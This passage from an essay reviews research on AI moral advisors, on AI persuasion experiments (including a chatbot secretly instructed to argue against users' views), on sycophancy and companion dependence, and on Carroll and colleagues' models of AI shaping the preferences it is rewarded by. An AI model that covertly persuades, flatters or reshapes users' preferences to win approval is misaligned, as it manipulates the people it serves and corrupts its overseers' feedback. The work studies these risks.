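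Their main example is a diner who cares about animals and wants a restaurant that doesn't serve factory-farmed meat. Signs and menus could easily mislead her, but software could check where each restaurant buys its meat. The advisor would make her better at acting on a value she already has.

Martin's choice is harder because his values conflict. Suppose he tells the advisor that loyalty to friends matters most, then fairness, then income. The advisor turns this ranking into weights and scores each applicant out of ten.

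| | Weight | The nurse | The friend's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 50% | 2 | 9 |
| Fairness | 30% | 9 | 3 |
| Income | 20% | 5 | 7 |
| Weighted score | | 4.7 | 6.8 |

The advisor recommends the son. If Martin had put fairness first and loyalty second, the nurse would have won 6.1 to 5.6. The advisor also usefully checks the nurse's reference, because Martin mentioned that her children would be noisy, and finds that her last landlord had no complaints. If it includes Savulescu and Maslen's monitoring, it also warns him that he has slept only four hours and advises him to decide tomorrow.

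Lara and Deckers object that Martin has done very little. He could accept the recommendation without understanding how it follows from his values, and if the advisor stopped working, he would probably decide no better than before. They want an assistant that asks questions and leaves the answer to him, as Socrates did. It would check his facts, concepts and logic, tell him about ethical theories and common opinion, and warn him when he is in no state to decide. It could also advise him on how to carry out his decision.

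This assistant has Martin propose an answer first, and he chooses the son. When the assistant asks why, he says that he can trust him. It asks what evidence he has that the nurse is less trustworthy. He has none, but says that families like hers are noisy. It asks what he means by "families like hers", and he is uncomfortable answering. The assistant then reminds him that he said everyone should have a fair chance at the flat, and asks how that fits with choosing the son because he knows the father. Martin eventually chooses the nurse, and the assistant helps him think about how to tell his friend.

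Martin might also have kept to his first choice, perhaps because he had promised his friend the flat months ago. Lara and Deckers would count that as a success if he could now defend his choice. But they admit that the assistant can't directly fix weakness of will. Martin might conclude that he should choose the nurse and then give in when his friend calls. Lara and Deckers hope that good arguments will also change what people feel, and that virtual reality could make the consequences of a choice more vivid.

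### Whose values should the assistant use?

The advisor helped Martin act on a loyalty that happens to favour people like himself. Michał Klincewicz objected to neutral assistants for this sort of reason. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) explain in *AI Moral Enhancement* that a user who starts with the wrong values may just apply them more consistently.

Giubilini and Savulescu have two replies. The first is to give the advisor "moral filters" that stop it from recommending, for example, killing or stealing. A filter against racial discrimination would also be easy to defend, but it might not catch Martin's case, because loyalty to friends is a respectable value and he never mentioned race. The second is that surprising advice can make people reconsider. If someone asks for utilitarian advice and the advisor tells her to give away half her income, she may decide to give a third, or conclude that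 she isn't a utilitarian. This reply works only when the advice is unwelcome, and Martin's advisor told him what he wanted to hear.

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a 2024 paper by Giubilini, Savulescu and three others, acknowledges that earlier advisors failed to account for how often people's values change and how poorly people may know them. It proposes a language model personalised to each user. Such a model might show Martin that he has turned down every Black applicant in ten years, which would be valuable. But if it learned his values from those same ten years of choices, it could treat his prejudice as one of his values.

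The obvious alternative is to give the advisor values of its own. Volkman and Gabriels think the choice between these two kinds of advisor is a dilemma. An advisor that only makes users better informed and more consistent respects their different values but does little to make them morally better, while one that promotes a particular moral view can improve only those who already roughly share it. Everyone else must either obey it or carry on as before, so for them it is close to an exhaustive system.

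This dilemma is less serious for some values than for others. Designers could reasonably make every advisor refuse to help landlords discriminate by race, since hardly anyone would object and such discrimination is already illegal in many countries. But they have no agreed standard for deciding how far loyalty may outweigh fairness. Thoughtful people disagree about that, and Martin's two rankings gave opposite results.

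The Socratic assistant is meant to avoid this problem. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that it can be neutral between moral views because it relies only on standards of good reasoning. But someone has to decide which questions it asks. The assistant began by asking Martin why he trusted the nurse less. If it had begun by asking what he owed to a friend of thirty years, he might have chosen the son. Both questions are fair, and neither contains a mistake in logic.

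One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is whether the user knows that his value isn't a common one. Volkman and Gabriels mention Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. An assistant that compared people's values with prevailing opinion would have put that question to Parks but not to the bus driver. It might have helped her sharpen her reasons, but only she would have had to defend herself.

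The later version of the assistant would also train users to imagine how other people think and feel. To stay neutral, it would only help users understand others, without urging them to care. But it must still choose whether Martin imagines being the nurse, who needs a home for her children, or the friend, who has already told his son the good news. Asking about both would be fairer, but the assistant can't ask about everyone a decision affects, so its designers will always have some influence over what seems relevant.

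Volkman and Gabriels point out that the real Socrates had opinions and wasn't a "neutral librarian". They propose replacing the single neutral assistant with several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that argue with the user and one another. Martin could discuss friendship with a virtual Confucius and then hear a virtual Epictetus disagree. Each mentor's bias would be easier to see because the mentor would be openly Confucian or Stoic. Volkman and Gabriels admit that this would make moral thinking harder, but consider that an advantage. The weakness is that Martin can stop as soon as one mentor agrees with him.

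Landes, Voinea and Uszkai suggest in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) that advisors should inspire people to act morally instead of telling them what to do. This might help Martin when his friend calls. It also gives the system more influence over his motives, so it matters even more what the system inspires him to do.

### Does morality resist computation?

Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues that all these designs rely on too simple an account of moral thinking. If programmers write moral rules into a machine, they have to decide beforehand which rule takes priority when two conflict, as with the weights in Martin's case. If a machine learns from human behaviour instead, it will copy what people do without being able to judge whether it is right. In one experiment Richter describes, a simulated robot learned to attend to crying babies on its way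 to fetch milk, but only because the people it copied had done so.

Unlike the milk robot, chatbots can discuss reasons, but Richter thinks they have hidden assumptions. Pfeffer and colleagues found that more recent versions of ChatGPT mostly gave utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. A user who doesn't know this may mistake one side of an old dispute for neutral advice. Richter's example is a proposal to save money by denying expensive treatment to elderly people, which may look sensible if we add up costs and benefits, but not if we think everyone deserves equal respect.

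Richter concludes that such systems can't improve us morally without a much deeper account of moral competence. This seems too strong. Parents and teachers have made children more honest for centuries without an agreed theory of moral competence, and an assistant might do some good in the same way.

Richter's point about resistance is better. He thinks people need some opposition to learn to judge for themselves, as does Neugnot-Cerioli, who worries about teenagers whose AI companions rarely disagree with them. Richter therefore thinks that advisors which mainly affirm what people already prefer could hold back their moral development. He sees more promise in systems that irritate users into reflection, provided experiments show they work.

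### What experiments have tested

There is little evidence so far, and most of it concerns whether people trust AI's moral advice. Richter mentions several studies. Krügel and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice but still influenced users' judgements. In 2025 Dillion and colleagues found that people considered a language model's advice more trustworthy than an expert ethicist's. Landes, Francis and Everett reported in 2026 that people defer to moral advice from AI, but not blindly.

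If people follow inconsistent advice, an advisor that issues recommendations could easily lead them astray, which favours a design that makes them think. But these studies don't show that questioning by an AI system makes anyone reason better. Lara and Deckers propose a design and argue for it, and Volkman and Gabriels say that whether AI mentors would work is an empirical question.

Older research suggests that Socratic questions might embarrass many users without changing their minds. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who had consensual sex once, using contraception. Most people condemned it immediately and then looked for reasons. Many kept to their verdict even after repeatedly failing to justify it, though some changed their minds when they had more time and a good argument.

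A proper test would resemble the best experiments on AI tutors, which assign people to groups at random and test them later without AI. People could spend a month with a Socratic assistant, an advisor, or neither, and later reason about a new dilemma on their own. Graders would mark their reasoning without knowing which group they had been in. Volkman and Gabriels would judge it by its clarity, cogency, profundity and sensitivity. Graders could probably agree on whether someone had contradicted themselves, but they might disagree about profundity for the same reasons that people disagree about ethics.

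Even high marks might mislead, because a month's training could give Martin a more polished excuse for choosing his friend's son. Researchers would also need to see what he does. They could send landlords pairs of applications that are identical except that one name sounds Nigerian and the other English, and compare how often each group of landlords replies to each name.

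## How far can AI change what people believe and want?

Sending landlords like Martin pairs of applications would show what they do, but not why. Martin might let the flat to the nurse only because he knows his assistant keeps a record, which would be a change in behaviour. He might have learned that her last landlord had no complaints, which would be a change in belief. He might feel generous on Tuesday but favour his friend's son again by Friday, which would be a passing change in preference. Or he might have come to care more about fairness than loyalty in most of his decisions, which would be a change in his lasting values.

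Critics of enhancement worry most about lasting values. Experiments with AI have mostly measured beliefs and opinions, often within minutes of a conversation.

### How much people change their minds anyway

People's moral judgements shift even when no AI is arguing with them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the details rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them.

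The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They did so most often when a pair involved many trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, based on their choices in each session. These estimates agreed slightly less the further apart two sessions were.

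Some of this is probably noise, and some may be people working out what they think. Researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone. Many participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired of reading or had decided what mattered. The study also covered only days, and the participants' choices didn't affect who received a kidney.

This baseline affects how we should read the experiments on AI. Suppose 1,000 people judge a pair of patients and 500 choose patient A. A week later, 15 percent of each side switch, so 75 people leave A, 75 join, and A still has 500. If an AI system had argued for A in the meantime and won over 20 more people, A would have 520. A large enough experiment with a control group can detect those 20 extra switches, but nobody can tell which of the 95 people who switched to A did so because of the AI. Users may therefore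 be wrong about whether a chatbot changed their minds.

### When the AI argues openly

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran nearly 19,000 conversations with almost 7,000 people. In most of them, a participant rated her agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes exchanging messages with someone arguing for it, and rated it again. Nobody told her whether she was talking to a person or an AI system. Compared with a non-political chat, members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13.

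The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, which brought them to 9.7. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as they did. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted very well how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

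This makes open persuasion less defensible than it looks. If people respond to how many claims they hear, and about as readily to false claims as to true ones, their thinking is less sensitive to reasons than it appears, even though the participants heard reasons and could answer them, as Kass would want.

The AI also changed behaviour. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by less than 7 pence.

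Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, there was no detectable effect on a new donation. A shift of 1.9 points is still impressive for 15 minutes of typing, but it doesn't have to involve any change in values. Someone who hears that a policy would help poor children may support it because she has always cared about them.

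Other experiments find that AI persuades people effectively. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Support for candidates seems harder to change than opinions on policy. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes American trials in which a six-minute conversation with AI shifted candidate support by nearly 4 points out of 100. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but attempts to use AI to make them more confident failed.

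### When the AI hides its aim

A company that wanted to sway its users probably wouldn't tell them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot to test how well hidden persuasion works. For four weeks, 3,160 American voters used it for everyday tasks. For the next eight weeks, some of them got a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

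| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |

The vote is the easiest measure to understand but the least reliable. Velez and colleagues calculated it afterwards from one survey question, and the true effect of the hidden arguments could be anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Even the 0.034 estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

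The chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden group had seen it mention the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. That brought the share to 60 percent. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Passing remarks also seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Among people who did receive the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities were no more persuaded than the rest.

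The tenfold difference is also partly due to timing. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect as soon as the conversation ended, whereas the effect of the hidden arguments had already had time to fade. If the conversation's effect faded as much as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05. This comparison is rough because the studies covered different countries and issues, and the effect of the hidden arguments would presumably also fade with more time.

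Much of the alarm about AI persuasion comes from experiments that pay people to sit through an argument, but in ordinary life people mostly talk to chatbots about other things. So the result is fairly reassuring about secret political campaigns. The secret campaigning also lost the chatbot some goodwill, as users in the hidden group were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

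This evidence is less reassuring about tutors, planners and companions. A chatbot can argue for basic income only when the conversation offers an opening, but Georgia's assistant affects her priorities every time it plans her week. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that comes closer to her case. Before the main study, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which for some of them was instructed to present social media favourably. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. An undisclosed slant can evidently change attitudes when the conversation is already about the relevant subject.

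### When nobody is trying to persuade

AI can also change opinions while it is helping with something else. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of the writing assistant that shifted people's views in Jakesch and colleagues' earlier experiment. In it, 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an assistant offered to complete their sentences. The researchers had deliberately biased its suggestions, but a commercial assistant could lean one way without anyone intending it. Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and by more than when people read a text making the case. Most didn't notice, and warning them didn't help. Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested text.

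*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. When suggestions appear quickly, writers stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging the ones on the screen. A writer who rejects a suggested sentence about wrongful executions has still spent time thinking about that topic instead of ideas she would have come up with on her own.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues surveyed people right after they wrote, so the changes may have been temporary. Other studies measure only what people say or do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and AI models turned those views into paragraphs. People could edit the paragraphs until they were accurate, but they did so only 23 percent of the time, and usually lightly. Someone who posts such a paragraph may be expressing a view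 that isn't quite theirs, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

Agreement with an AI system can be superficial too. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Some may have come to see the faces differently, while others may just have assumed the AI knew better.

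Flattery affects judgements that matter more to people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested chatbots that flattered people about a personal conflict against chatbots that didn't. People who got the flattering version rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also thought more highly of its answers and were more likely to want to use it again.

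This seems to contradict the finding that AI can't make people more confident. The topic may explain the difference, since many people have already heard the arguments for their own politics, but after a quarrel with a friend they hope someone will take their side. The flattery study measured people's view of one quarrel and what they intended to do about it. A person who hears every week that she was right might come to value apology and compromise less, but it would take a much longer study to show that.

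### A month with a friendly machine

The best evidence on how far AI can change what people want comes from the same four-week trial as the earlier finding that users grow attached to warmer AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI system for five to ten minutes every weekday. They adjusted activity inside the model to vary its manner from cold and formal to eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant one of five settings.

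At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people with warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more than people with cold versions did. Nearly a quarter of all participants came to like their AI less while wanting it more, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will develop this pattern. The warm versions did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

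A wish for AI companionship is closer to what critics of enhancement fear than an opinion about basic income is, because it concerns what someone wants in her life. Repetition seems to matter, since in a separate group who talked to the AI only once, those with warm versions showed no detectable increase in that wish a month later. After a month with a warm version, people were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, but a single conversation had no detectable effect on that belief.

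Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on self-reports, and they didn't check whether anyone went on to find an AI companion. Their one test of behaviour was whether participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Forty-four percent did, but on average participants weren't significantly more likely to do so with the warm versions than with the cold ones. The model was also far smaller than the leading ones, which might be better at making people want to come back.

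Other studies of companions have measured wellbeing or social life instead of wants. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to three weeks with Replika or to a comparison activity, and looked for effects on their relationships with other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. A year is unusually long for this research, but the study didn't assign anyone to use a companion, and nearly two-thirds of the users didn't answer the second survey.

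### What shows up in real conversations

Experiments can't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team of Anthropic and outside researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude to look for conversations that might distort what a user believes about the world, judges to be right, or does. Claude's ratings were nearly always within one level of human raters' on a four-level scale.

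Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some distortion. For instance, users asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted Claude's confident verdict, or asked Claude for the exact words to send.

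These figures measure what might happen, but Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs that it had happened. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Some people sent a message Claude had written for them, then came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no one whose value judgements had changed in a way that was untrue to their own values.

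That is weak evidence that such changes don't happen, as Sharma and colleagues say. They looked at each conversation separately, so they could detect a change only if the user mentioned it there. Georgia would never have mentioned hers, because she didn't know about it. She might well have given the conversation a thumbs-up too, since users rated conversations with a higher risk of distortion more favourably than average. Their ratings fell only when they had come to regret what they did or decided.

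### Values over years

None of these studies tracked anyone's values over years, and the short ones could easily miss a slow change. Georgia's concern for security rose by 1.5 points out of 100 each month. When Kirk and colleagues estimated the effect of warm AI on the wish for companionship, their margin of error was about 2.6 points either way, even with about 2,000 participants. If AI had shifted everyone's concern for security as fast as Georgia's, a trial like that would probably not have detected the change. After a year, the shift would be 18 points, which such a trial would almost certainly detect.

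But we can't assume that small monthly changes add up. Most of the effect of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations disappeared within months, and Velez and colleagues found no sign in their weekly surveys that hidden arguments became more persuasive over eight weeks. Perhaps opinions about basic income drift back because little in daily life reinforces the change. By contrast, an assistant that plans someone's week every Sunday would influence her about fifty times a year.

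## Is aligning AI to human preferences circular if AI can change them?

Georgia's assistant filled her weeks with short tasks because other users rated them highly, and after more than a year she preferred short tasks herself. The obvious way for its maker to check whether the assistant is aligned with her is to see whether it gives her what she now prefers. The assistant passes this check, but it would also have passed if it had changed her twice as much.

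Someone who thinks this makes alignment circular could argue as follows:

1. An AI system is aligned with a person if it does what she prefers.
2. What she prefers depends partly on what the system has done to her.
3. So whether the system is aligned with her depends partly on what it has done to her preferences.
4. So a system can become aligned by changing her, without behaving any better.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) similarly argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if people form their preferences partly by interacting with a system, the system helps produce the signals its developers train it on. A developer who looks only at satisfaction can't tell whether the system respects its users or has shaped them to be satisfied.

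The argument conflates three problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that helps to separate them. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food.

One problem is that the target is undefined. "Do what Alice prefers" doesn't specify whether to follow her preferences from before or after they change, and the assistant can't follow both. This would be true even if the assistant had no influence on her, and a friend who had made her the same promise would face the same problem.

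Another problem is that the system may gain an incentive to change the preferences it is meant to satisfy. Suppose developers train the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health earns better ratings than nagging her to eat vegetables, so training favours soothing, whether or not anyone intended it.

The remaining problem is that Alice's satisfaction, though real, is weak evidence that the assistant served her well. She ends up eating burgers without guilt. A customer's satisfaction is normally a good sign of good service, but an assistant that had merely lowered Alice's standards would get the same ratings. Her approval would be equally weak evidence if the assistant had never learned from ratings, and so had no incentive to soothe her, but did so by accident.

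### Preferences have dates

Strictly speaking, none of this is circular. A circular definition is useless because you need the answer before you can apply it, as with "an aligned system does what aligned people want". Alice's case is different because she has a preference about fast food on Monday, before the assistant has done anything, and nothing that happens later can change what she preferred that day. A developer could build a system to serve her Monday preferences, and anyone with a record of them could check on Friday whether it had.

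The argument describes a feedback loop, like a heater that is supposed to bring a room up to the temperature on its dial but can also turn the dial down to match the cold room. Nobody would want such a heater, but there is nothing illogical about it.

Aligning AI to the preferences people held on a fixed date avoids the circularity, but someone has to pick the date. If it is Monday, the assistant must ignore any later change in what Alice wants, even if her doctor calls on Wednesday to say that the diagnosis was wrong. If it is Friday, the assistant has had all week to influence her preferences. Sometimes no suitable date exists. A girl who has had an AI tutor since she was four has no adult preferences from before the tutor, and many adults have already used recommender systems for years.

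Even when a question is well timed, its wording can affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures are equivalent. A slanted question presumably changes preferences much less than a year of slanted advice, so this doesn't rule out relying on preferences from a particular date. But developers can't measure those preferences without some risk of changing them.

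### A model in which preferences change

Carroll and colleagues asked what an AI system would do if it satisfied people's preferences from each of the obvious dates as well as possible. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task that a system learns through rewards. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

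In a standard Markov Decision Process, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, in which the reward function can change, including through the system's own actions. In one of their examples, Bob's AI system can expose him to conspiracy theories.

| Symbol | What it stands for | In Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world, each written s | Only one, since nothing outside Bob changes |
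| Θ | The person's possible states of mind, each written θ | Bob as he naturally is, and Bob as a believer |
| A | The actions open to the system, each written a | Show him conspiracy theories, or do nothing |
| T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a) | The probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ | Showing him the theories makes him a believer, and doing nothing turns him back |
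| R_θ(s, a, s′) | The score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that step | The numbers below |

Here, "state of mind" includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods developers use to learn what people want don't cleanly separate the three.

Natural Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. Bob the believer scores them at 100 and −100. Each Bob applies his scores to the other's situation too, so natural Bob wants the system to leave him alone even if he becomes a believer. No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

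Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, in which Bob scores each step according to his state of mind at that step. This seems fair, since he is the one living through it. The first exposure scores −100 because natural Bob is still doing the scoring, but each later one scores +100.

| Steps counted | Total if the system always shows him theories | Total if it always leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
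| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Turning Bob into a believer yields more reward from the third step onward. The system will do this if the total reward is high enough, even if it has no goal of promoting conspiracy theories.

Adding the two Bobs' scores makes sense only if a point from one is worth the same as a point from the other, and neither Bob has any reason to accept that. A sceptic could say that if natural Bob dreads becoming a believer, he should score the first exposure at −10,000. But the believer could then score each later exposure at 10,000, natural Bob could go lower still, and so on without end.

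Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of a person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a man scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, he scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions of him would rather the system left him alone. Doing so for three steps earns a total reward of 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 45 (0 + 20 + 25).

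### The reluctant poet

The natural remedy is to use the scores the person gave at the start. This is initial reward, the mathematical version of Alice's Monday. It works for natural Bob because the system leaves him alone. It also seems to remove any reason to tamper with people, because their later scores don't count.

An example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what is wrong with it. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one wouldn't make him happy, but he hasn't acted on this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to do so, but he would then find that he dislikes being a poet and would score each further step of that life at −10.

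By Derek's initial scores, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep pushing. After fifty steps, his own current scores add up to −500, but the system doesn't count them because it still optimizes for preferences he no longer has. It has also changed his preferences a good deal, although it gained nothing from the change itself. Living the life he first wanted happened to make him hate it. Real-time reward, which fails Bob, would have left Derek alone.

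Initial reward can also keep people as they are, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system first learns his scores, its best policy is to keep showing them to him. If he stops believing by chance, the system will make him a believer again, against his wishes at that time. A therapy chatbot could lock in Charlie's preferences in a similar way. He approves of his unhealthy habits of thought when he signs up, so a chatbot that learned his preferences at that point would encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

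Developers could update the scores every month, but this may not free anyone, because each month the believer would say he wanted more of the same.

### Looking further ahead, or less far

Bob was safe from influence as long as the system counted only two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long horizons, for cases with two possible states of mind, no randomness and no way back from the second to the first. They compare the long-run average reward per step after the system has influenced a person with the best average it could earn without influencing her. If the first is higher by any fixed margin, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence her when the horizon is long enough.

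The proof relies on the system losing a limited number of points once when it influences someone, while the gain keeps accumulating. Suppose a system loses 1,000 points through complaints and lost time when it changes a user's tastes, and the changed user then gives it 2 points a day more than she otherwise would have. The system breaks even after 500 days. A larger initial loss only delays the break-even day, because the first few steps make no difference to a long-run average.

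Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops, though the arithmetic in his case is similar. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a real system may never reach. But companies want to keep their users for years, and they look for systems that come closer to that policy.

Making AI systems look only a short way ahead helps limit their influence on users in two ways. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes fifty steps if its training covers only ten, and if influencing users lowers its reward at first, it may not have time to make up the loss. But a short horizon also leaves out the harm that influence does later. A recommender trained only to get the next click will choose a misleading headline, because the user's disillusionment comes afterwards. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon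 might let a recommender learn to addict its users.

Developers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, picking the one it predicted would lead to the longest session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of the system's own choices, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans for the whole session, because its measure of success already covers the whole session.

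### Eight ways to define the target

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In three of them (natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD), the baseline is what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Its appeal | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The total, with each step scored by the person as she is at that step | She is the one living through it | It pays to make her easier to please, as with Bob |
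| Final reward | The total, with every step scored by the person she ends up as | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can shape its own judge, so turning Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The total, with every step scored by the person she was at the start | Changing her later scores gains nothing | Lock-in, or a life she comes to hate, as with Derek |
| Natural shifts reward | The total, scored by the people she would have become without the system | She can grow, and changes made by the system don't count | It gives up on helping her grow in other ways, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
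| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of her preferences as it would have been | It rules out influence altogether | The system may be able to do little or nothing, and can't help her change |
| Myopic reward | The next step only, scored by the person she is now | The system can't invest in changing her | Misleading headlines, and a less capable system |
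| Privileged reward | The total, scored by one state of mind that someone has picked as correct | It works if they have picked well | Someone has to pick, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | No total: it looks for a policy that every possible version of her rates at least as highly as doing nothing, and that can't be improved for one version without costing another | It harms no version of her | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

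Some of these resemble what developers already do. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, since people click according to how they feel at the time. Chatbot developers commonly have people compare finished answers and train the model to produce the kind they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge the answer after it has affected them, as in final reward, which would help explain why chatbots flatter people. These matches are loose, and Carroll and colleagues class that method as myopic because it usually optimizes only for the next answer.

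The name ParetoUD combines "unambiguous desirability" with Pareto efficiency, economists' term for a situation where no one can gain without someone else losing. ParetoUD does permit some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would later prefer whichever career they had taken up, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst, so the system may persuade Taylor to choose either one.

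Most people's possible selves don't agree like this. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test, so a system that followed the test would often do nothing. For some products, it isn't clear what would count as doing nothing. A news feed has to put something first, just as the canteen has to put something at eye level.

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and would set limits on it instead. For instance, they would not allow a system to bring a person's daily wants into lasting conflict with her deeper commitments, or to lead her through changes that she would reject when she looked back. The limit on conflict might have protected Derek. The second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob the believer looks back with pleasure. They also propose limits on manipulation and on distorting beliefs, and Bob's protection would have to come mostly from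 those.

### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a ninth objective would succeed where these eight fail. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

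These numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Yet many people who are appalled by what happens to Bob would welcome Diana's trainer, or at least mind it much less. Any general formula that takes only the numbers as input has to treat the two cases alike, so if it protects Bob, it also leaves Diana on the couch. Developers could favour natural Bob and energetic Diana, but they would be relying on a judgement that isn't in the numbers.

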